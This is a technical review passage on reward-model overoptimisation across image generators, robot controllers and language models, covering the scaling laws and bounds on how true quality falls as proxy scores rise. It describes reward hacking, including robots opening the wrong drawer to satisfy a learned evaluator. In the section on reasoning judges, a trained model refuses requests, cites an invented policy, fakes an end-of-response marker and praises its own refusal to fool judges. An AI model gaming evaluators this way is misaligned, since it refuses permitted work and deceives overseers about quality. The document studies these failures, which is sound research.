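Direct gradients raise the proxy score faster than DDPO does. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4. In the AlignProp experiments, AlignProp raised the aesthetic score from 5.73 to 8.94 after 100 epochs, compared with 7.18 for DDPO. On HPSv2, AlignProp reached 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same hardware.

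AlignProp's extra score partly reflected better images. After HPSv2 training, people judged images from AlignProp, the faster method, to be of higher quality than DDPO's in 82% of comparisons and a better match to the prompt in 64%.

Zhang and colleagues compared images from AlignProp and DDPO at a matched aesthetic score of about 7, and both methods had already lost variety. AlignProp used one painting style throughout. DDPO's pictures looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for prompts such as "shark" and "fish". Zhang and colleagues describe policy gradient methods, such as DDPO, as less prone to overoptimisation but slower. They also found that DDPO learned faster and overoptimised more with 100 updates per epoch than with two, so the type of gradient is not the only cause of overoptimisation.

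Direct gradients overoptimise after fewer updates because they optimise faster in general. It is less certain that they exploit the evaluator more at any given proxy score. The reported failure points, two epochs for AlignProp's full gradient and 25,000 images for DDPO, come from different evaluators or settings, so they do not settle the question. DDPO often does not reach the highest scores, so the methods cannot be compared there.

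### Newer methods that try to keep quality and variety

Zhang and colleagues proposed TDPO-R, a policy gradient method with a critic that estimates a separate reward for each denoising step. Every ten epochs, the method resets the critic's active parts. In cross-reward tests, it did better than DDPO, AlignProp and a version with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Resetting the inactive parts instead made overoptimisation worse, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that inactive parts limit how closely the critic can fit a flawed reward.

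Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, combined the evaluator's gradient with a KL penalty. Their method, SQDF, never sends the gradient through the long chain of steps. It takes one denoising step to reach yₜ₋₁, and a second network f, trained separately to jump from a noisy image to a finished one, predicts the result. Training then minimises

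−γᵗ⁻¹ · r̂(f(yₜ₋₁)) + α · KL,

where KL measures how far this step has moved from the original model's and α sets the strength of the penalty. The factor γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to early steps, where the prediction of the finished image is least reliable. SQDF also stores earlier images and reuses them, so that rare, high-scoring pictures are not forgotten.

In tests on Stable Diffusion, ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but their images became much less varied and matched the prompt much less closely. DDPO did not reach a comparable aesthetic score. Kang and colleagues report that SQDF reached higher target scores than these methods while keeping its images varied. They measured how well images matched the prompt with HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore, so this part of the result depends on other learned evaluators.

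A simpler remedy is to multiply the added LoRA weights by a number below 1 after training, which moves the model part of the way back to its original state. Clark and colleagues found that this worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty when they trained on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore. It also takes only one training run, whereas each strength of KL penalty needs its own.

Other researchers have extended direct-gradient training to non-differentiable rewards. The 2025 survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* describes LaSRO, which fits a differentiable surrogate to the reward and trains fast one- or two-step generators against it. Training can then exploit errors in the surrogate as well as in the reward, as it can with learned predictors of PESQ.

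### When success and exploitation rise together

Researchers also train robots with evaluators that take images as input. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what robots learn from them. The controllers were diffusion models that generate short sequences of movements instead of pictures, trained with a policy gradient over the denoising steps, as in DDPO. The main evaluator, a frozen model called Robometer, takes eight frames of video and the instruction and predicts the probability that the robot succeeded. A simulator separately recorded what the robot did.

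In the main task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In a *wrong-object failure*, it opened the upper drawer instead. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and the researchers tested the resulting controllers on 512 starting situations. For comparison, they trained other controllers on the simulator's exact record of task completion.

| Training signal | Success | Wrong-object failures |
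|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned evaluator | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Exact task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Training with either learned evaluator made the robot better at the task but also more likely to open the wrong drawer. The success rate never fell, so an engineer who watched only that number would have seen no sign of exploitation. The problem also occurred on a real robot arm, where wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after Robometer training and to 10.0% after training on exact completion.

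Robometer had also looked accurate before training. On the original controller's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved very little, and those are easy to recognise. Against wrong-object failures alone, a success scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Wrong-object failures made up about 17% of all failures, so they hardly affected the overall figure:

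0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

Robometer seems to detect that a drawer has opened, but not which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, the model still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

Wrong-object failures can become more common even if they score slightly lower than successes. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible controller multiplies the original probability of each attempt by exp(r̂/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. Suppose every attempt scores exactly its group's average and β is 0.5. The factors are then 3.6 for successes, 3.4 for wrong-object failures and 1.4 for the rest. Successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to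 23%, while the other failures become less common. This is fairly close to what training produced.

Under weak optimisation, a kind of failure becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the attempts it can replace. An engineer can check this before training by running the original controller for 120 to 512 attempts, labelling the results and comparing the average scores. The check was correct in all nine of the main studies, and the researchers had made seven of those predictions before training.

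In the clearest test, the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone. The original controller chose a cube by its position, so whenever it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. The check predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. After Robometer training, the rate of stacking the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

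Gentler optimisation only slowed the problem, so Luo and colleagues changed the reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. A robot therefore got no credit for opening the wrong drawer. Training on this reward raised success on the drawer task to 31.3% and left wrong-object failures at 16.0%, almost the same as training on exact completion. The method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. A simpler rule, giving no reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

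## How true quality changes as optimisation continues

Tracking true quality through a whole training run requires true scores for thousands of outputs at every stage, and human ratings cost too much for that. Studies of language models therefore use a *gold reward model*, a large fixed model whose scores stand in for human judgement. Researchers use it to generate preference labels for training data, fit smaller evaluators to those labels, and optimise a language model against the smaller evaluators. The gold model can then score any output at little cost.

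### The first measurements of the whole curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and evaluators ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as better. The researchers kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing. They shifted all scores so that the starting language model's average was zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

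They then optimised against each frozen evaluator, using either best-of-n or PPO, a policy gradient method. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter evaluator, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). The best of 100 described a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The gold model rated the pothole answer slightly above the sponge, which few people would do. Using a gold model makes the experiment practical, but the model makes errors that this design cannot detect.

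### Measuring how far the model has moved

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one:

KL = E[log(p(y; θ)/p₀(y))].

Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing y, and the average is over the optimised model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the optimised model produces only the best 1% of its original outputs, in their original proportions, each of those outputs has become 100 times as likely, so the divergence is log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

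For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank the starting model's outputs by proxy score, and let u be the fraction that score below a given output. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws, its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection has made that output more likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

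KL = E[log n + (n − 1) log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the highest of n draws. Ten draws correspond to 1.4 nats and 1,000 draws to 5.9. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69.

The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same or have the same score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that without this assumption the formula is only an upper limit. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 for 1,000 draws. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. Long answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers may not. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends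 the upper limit to a wider class of models, including those with continuous outputs.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score over the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted their data well:

best-of-n:  R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning:  R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the evaluator and differ between the two methods. In both formulas, α sets how steeply the gold score rises, and β sets how strongly its curve bends downward.

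True quality peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β·e^(α/β − 1).

In an example with invented constants, α is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and β is 0.2 for both.

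| KL divergence (nats) | Draws needed for best-of-n | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | – | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 225 | – | – | 0.88 |

Best-of-n is hard to overdo by accident. In this example, going from 1,400 draws to 60,000 takes more than 40 times as much compute and loses only 0.09 of the gain. Reinforcement learning passes its peak if the engineer just leaves it running. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The formula gives a gain of zero when d reaches e ≈ 2.7 times its value at the peak, so a run that lasts about 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak would lose everything it had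 gained.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the formula's predictions. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from small divergences to larger ones, but it has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rose roughly linearly with d.

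### Larger evaluators, more data and larger language models

Larger evaluators gave higher gold scores. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the evaluator's size. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, and only β fell as the evaluator grew. The peak depends on β through an exponential, so a small change in β moves it a lot. In the example above, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 would double the peak gain to 3.0 and move it from 55 nats to about 400. A small error in estimating β therefore gives a poor forecast of when to stop.

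More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, evaluators of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas going through the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected, though they compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. The models had 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and were trained against the same evaluator. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

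Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisers. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for the same rise in gold score, and also for the same fall. Some changes to a model add divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the scores at first, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

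### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods train a language model on preference data without fitting a reward model first. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the same reweighting rule as the drawer-opening example: under a KL penalty of strength λ, the best possible model's probabilities are proportional to p₀(y)·exp(r̂(y)/λ). Rearranging this gives

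r̂(y) = λ log(p(y; θ)/p₀(y)) + a constant.

DPO puts this expression into the usual loss for reward models, where the constant has no effect. Training then adjusts the language model directly, so the same weights are both the evaluator and the network it evaluates.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of λ for each. They measured each model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged its summary better than the one in the dataset. As the divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Where λ allowed a large divergence, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

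Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall but are not enough to distinguish the two formulas.

Larger models clearly overoptimised less. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly overoptimised. This fits the earlier results, because in DPO a larger model is also a larger evaluator.

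These methods have no separate evaluator scoring unfamiliar outputs, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the preference data leave most of the model undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two comparisons, both between the first and second answers, with each winning once. The DPO loss is lowest whenever those two answers are equally probable. Each could have a probability of 50%, or both could have almost none, with nearly all the probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted probability to sequences absent from the data. The controllers in Hopper's dataset left many directions of weight space undetermined in the same way.

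### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one for the best gain that an engineer can achieve. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the divergence, the gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

If K is smaller than log M, the engineer is not optimising hard enough to use all the information in the data. If K is larger, the data are the limit, and more optimisation cannot help.

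The proof uses a simplified setting with a large set of possible answers, whose true scores are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A random fraction p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt. The engineer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the scores. The starting model picks relevant answers regardless of their quality. Two separate arguments show that the gain is limited.

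The first argument concerns the divergence. A model whose choices ignore quality gains nothing on average, and a standard inequality limits how much the average can change when the model moves by K nats. For every positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why the gold score initially rises in proportion to d in the measurements of Gao and colleagues.

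The second argument is based on the number of answers in the data. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the best guess for its score is the average. At best, the engineer can therefore pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which raises the expected score by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

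To show that this limit is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons. This ranks the answers, so the engineer can choose the best relevant one. About p√(2M) answers are now relevant, instead of 2pM. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the gain falls short of the upper limit by a factor of about √2. The same law holds with noisy labels, although the guaranteed gain is smaller.

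The useful divergence therefore grows like log(pM), so doubling the data adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or only about 0.35 nats by the constructive half of the proof. In best-of-n, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats, so twice as much data justifies at most about twice as many draws. The effect on quality is smaller still. With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, log(pM) is 8.0 and the limit is about 4.0σ. Another 300,000 comparisons would raise it to about 4.2σ.

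Aouad and colleagues then tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and evaluators of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts, and fitted evaluators to between 600 and 300,000 of them. They tried many values of n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded each evaluator's highest average gold score. They also reweighted the same answers by exp(r̂/λ), which imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

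For the smallest evaluator with best-of-n, a straight line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Slow, logarithmic growth is therefore well supported, but the square root is less certain. √log M fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger evaluators with noiseless labels, but the difference was negligible for the smallest evaluator, and log M fitted very slightly better with noisy labels.

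These fits test how the height of the peak grows with M, not where the peak lies, so the figure of 0.69 nats per doubling comes from the theory. The gold scores were skewed rather than normally distributed. The experiment used no human labels and did not train a language model against the evaluators.

The law describes a ceiling on true quality that levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a decline. These can both be true because the proof uses an ideal evaluator, which predicts an average score for every answer the data don't cover, and optimising harder against it does no damage. Real evaluators wrongly give some unfamiliar answers high scores, which makes true quality fall instead of levelling off.

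### Evaluators that reason before scoring

Most evaluators in these studies produce a score directly. Generative evaluators, often called judges, can reason first or work from a *rubric*, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. True quality still rises and then falls when the evaluator uses a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions with rubric rewards. The model's gold score, measured on harder questions from outside its training data, peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps. By step 600 the gold score had fallen, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%.

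*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason with judges that do not. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that writes out its reasoning, and the judges used in training had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained three language models with GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores several answers to a prompt relative to each other. Judges without reasoning produced the familiar rise and fall in true quality at every size. With larger judges, quality peaked higher and fell later, as in the 2022 experiments.

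With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers inspected 100 outputs from one of the models trained against these judges, and all of them followed the same strategy. The model refused the request, cited an invented policy that banned exactly that request, inserted a line marking the end of the response, and then added an assessment praising the refusal. The strategy still worked after the researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the model beat the baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

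The rising gold score was therefore a sign that the network was exploiting the gold judge too. The small judges had probably picked up the gold judge's weaknesses by learning from its written reasoning as well as its scores. When judges were trained to match only the scores, the gold score rose and then fell as usual. Copying the reasoning had raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge only from 85.1 to 85.9 out of 100, so a test of agreement would hardly have distinguished the two kinds of judge.

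*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for short stories, which gave verdicts without reasoning. Smaller judges, some that reasoned first and some that answered directly, were trained on those verdicts. They then compared pairs of new stories while a language model trained on their choices with DPO. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the language model trained with the direct judge wrote better stories by the gold judge's standard. Its average advantage at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons in three. After their peak, language models trained with reasoning judges lost 130 points on average,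 compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges.

Training a judge for longer could make it worse at training a writer. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Larger judges still trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. With reasoning judges, the true quality of larger writers peaked sooner, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion. Gao and colleagues saw no such difference between their two model sizes, but they compared the peaks by divergence, not by training steps.

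In both studies, the judges that worked most like the gold judge did best. Reasoning judges did best in Liu and colleagues' study, where the gold judge reasoned, and direct judges did best in Raychev and colleagues' study, where it answered directly. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that shared preferences explain part of their result. When they had a different large model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the direct judge's writer in 42, which is close to even. In one setting, 94% of that writer's stories opened with the same line. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods. These experiments show that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor way to choose an evaluator to optimise against, but they don't settle whether reasoning makes an evaluator safer for that purpose.

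### What carries over to direct gradient training

Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO use only the evaluator's scores, and the DPO experiments used only preferences between finished texts, so none of these experiments passed gradients back through a separate evaluator. Some of the conclusions still apply to training that does.

True quality also rises and then falls when a network is trained directly on the evaluator's gradients. The same curve appeared with the frozen Quality-Net, with image generators and with the evaluator of digit classifiers. The limit set by the data also applies in principle, because the proof by Aouad and colleagues places no condition on how the model is trained. However, the proof assumes that the scores of different outputs are unrelated. Two nearly identical recordings usually sound equally good, so a label on one tells us something about the other, and the real limit for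 sounds and images may be higher. Larger evaluators and more varied data probably help too, but these studies measured how evaluators score sampled outputs and never checked the evaluators' gradients, which this kind of training follows.

The formulas and their constants do not carry over to direct gradient training. They differ even between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and no comparable measurements exist for direct gradients. Best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely as before, so an output that the starting model produces once in a billion draws remains very rare after best-of-1,000. Direct gradient training can move a network to outputs that it would never have produced. *RRPO* (2025), which trains emotional speech synthesis through a differentiable reward model, warns that the direct gradient amplifies any flaw in that model and can rapidly lead to a degenerate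 solution.

KL divergence is a poor guide here too. If a speech enhancer gives one fixed output for each input, any change to that output makes the divergence infinite. Even where the divergence is finite, it does not depend on whether a change lines up with the evaluator's errors. The earlier evaluator had 10,000 coordinates and a linear error. If the network adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate, shifting every coordinate by 0.01 gives a divergence of 10,000 × 0.01²/(2 × 0.1²) = 50 nats, whichever way each one moves. The error typically changes by about 1 if the directions are random, but rises by about 80 if they follow the evaluator's gradient.

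## Which errors in the evaluator do harm

Every learned evaluator makes errors, but many have no effect on training, and a few speed it up. Whether an error does harm depends on which outputs it affects and how easily the optimiser can reach them.

### Three answers and a flawed evaluator

Suppose a language model can give only three answers to a question. One is poor and the model rarely gives it, but the evaluator scores it slightly higher than the other two.

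| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Poor | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

As in the drawer-opening example, ideal training with a KL penalty reweights the answers, in this case by exp(λ × proxy score). Here λ measures optimisation pressure, so a weaker penalty means a larger λ. (In the DPO formula, λ was the strength of the penalty, which is the reciprocal.)

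| λ | Good | Fair | Poor | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.86 | −0.06 |
| 160 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.65 | −1.00 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.40 | −1.00 |

At first the good answer replaces the fair one, because the evaluator ranks those two correctly. By λ = 30 the fair answer has almost disappeared, and more pressure mainly shifts probability from the good answer to the poor one. Best-of-n follows a similar curve. True quality peaks at 0.84 with four draws and drops to 0.47 with 100.

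The last column gives the correlation between true quality and proxy score among the answers the model currently produces. A small increase in λ makes answers that score above the current average more likely, so average true quality rises while this correlation is positive and falls once it is negative.

An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem. Given two different answers from the starting model, the evaluator scores the better one higher 92% of the time, and the poor answer contributes only 2.5% of the evaluator's mean squared error.

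As with best-of-n, adding the same error to every answer's score would change nothing, because rescaling the probabilities cancels it. Harm comes from errors that differ between answers. The evaluator overrates the poor answer by 0.24 and underrates the good one by 0.28. These errors differ by 0.52, slightly more than the true gap of 0.5, so the evaluator scores the poor answer higher. If the good answer scored 0.65 instead of 0.62, true quality would never fall, even though the evaluator would still overrate the poor answer by the same amount.

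### Low average error and poor coverage

The *regret* of an optimised model is the gap between its true score and the best true score it could have achieved. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) showed that low training error does not guarantee low regret. The 2ε bound does not rule out high regret here, because fitting the evaluator controls only its average error, and optimisation changes which outputs count in that average.

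Let p₀(y) be an output's starting probability and q(y) its probability after optimisation. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result, gives

average size of error after training ≤ √E₀[e²] · √E₀[(q/p₀)²],

where E₀ averages over the starting model's outputs. The first factor is the evaluator's typical error before training, and the second measures how poorly the starting outputs cover the final ones. The second factor is 1 if training changes nothing. If the trained model always gives an output that the starting model gave once in a million tries, the factor is 1,000. A typical error of 0.001 before training then allows an error of 1 afterwards.

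*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a related bound for training with a KL penalty. The regret depends on the evaluator's error on the labelled outputs, which shrinks with more labels, and on a coverage factor that can be arbitrarily large. In the worst case, a better method of fitting the evaluator cannot remove the dependence on coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, for every learning method, some true reward leads to regret of order √(Cε), where C measures coverage and ε is the error that remains because no evaluator of the chosen type can match the true reward exactly. More data does not reduce this part of the regret.

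An engineer can only partly check coverage. Language models assign a probability to every token, so q/p₀ is easy to calculate for a sampled output after training, but before training nobody knows which outputs the optimiser will reach. The coverage factor in *How to post-train on a surrogate* also depends on the model that the true reward would have produced, which is unknown.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

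*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a condition that is easier to test, which is that the proxy has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the behaviour of a starting policy. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, it defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the starting policy. Reward hacking in this sense begins later than overoptimisation. In the three-answer example, true quality peaks near λ = 30 but does not fall below its starting value until about λ = 120.

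Their theorem gives a lower limit on the change in the true score:

(change in J)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [(change in Ĵ)/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

Here σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the starting policy. The quantity χ² equals E₀[(q/p₀)²] − 1, which is the square of the coverage factor in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, minus 1. This quantity grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the starting policy rarely did. In one example, the optimised policy makes cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

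In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.88. At λ = 30, χ² is 0.95, and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.09, compared with an actual gain of 0.12. At λ = 160, χ² is 12, and the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.098. The actual loss is 0.093, so the guarantee can be close to the actual result.

An engineer can estimate ρ by labelling a sample of the starting model's outputs. But even a high ρ guarantees a gain only for a limited amount of optimisation. For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or about n/2. If the proxy scores are normally distributed and ρ is 0.9, the theorem stops guaranteeing any gain somewhere between 50 and 60 draws. Quality may still improve beyond that point, but the correlation no longer rules out a decline. After gradient training, χ² is hard to measure because a few outputs that the starting model almost never produced can dominate the average.

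### Rare but enormous errors

The bounds so far depend on typical errors, but the size of the rarest errors can matter more. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL limit gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors, because some model can reach any target proxy score while staying within any KL limit above zero.

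The proof sets the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, which raises the average by at least about c. Suppose the chance that a score exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. With t = 10,000, the average rises by 10 or more if scores above t occur once in 1,000 outputs. They originally occurred once in a trillion, but the KL divergence from the original distribution is only about 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it is about 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would take 50 nats.

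The new model behaves as before in 99.9% of cases, or more with the higher threshold. So if true quality is not itself heavy-tailed, its average hardly changes, and almost all of the gain in the proxy score is error. The theorem proves that such models exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it likely that training with a fixed KL limit would move toward such models, because once the proxy score is large, making a few outputs score even higher adds more to it than keeping the others good.

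The result is very different when the error has light enough tails and is independent of true quality. Since r̂ = r + e, ideal training multiplies each probability by

exp(λr̂) = exp(λr) · exp(λe).

If the evaluator's error e is independent of true quality r, the average of exp(λe) is the same at every level of quality, so true quality has the same distribution as it would under a perfect evaluator at the same λ. The error increases the KL divergence but doesn't lower quality. This argument fails for heavy-tailed errors because the average of exp(λe) is infinite.

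Independence is a strong requirement. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is standard normal and the evaluator is exact except when quality lies between −1 and 1. There it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails, but outputs of middling quality still dominate the highest scores. As the cutoff for selection rises, the average true quality of the selected outputs approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the noisy outputs those near 1 pass a high cutoff most easily.)

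Tails are easier to examine than independence. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models. They also used one of these models, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found no sign of a dangerous tail. Using the best sequence it found in 1% of outputs would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

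These are measurements of scores, not errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Still, light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors, so heavy tails probably do not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on quality, so features that raised the proxy score also made the answers worse.

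Capping the score excludes heavy tails, but this is safe only if extreme values do not matter to the task. A share-trading system with a capped reward, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Qualities that the evaluator ignores

An evaluator's errors depend especially directly on quality when it leaves out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of attributes, all of which people want to be high. The attributes compete for a limited resource, and the proxy rewards only some of them.

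Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The true utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The squares add up to 80, so revenue and engagement can rise at first without reducing the other two. Once the squares add up to 100, revenue and engagement can rise further only if diversity and well-being fall. If the two attributes in each pair stay equal, total utility reaches 20 when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1.

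Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could lower it further and use the freed resource to raise the proxy. They also prove that the loss of utility can be arbitrarily large if an ignored attribute can fall far enough and the possible states above any given level of utility form a bounded set. The second condition prevents unlimited growth in one attribute from making up for the loss of another.

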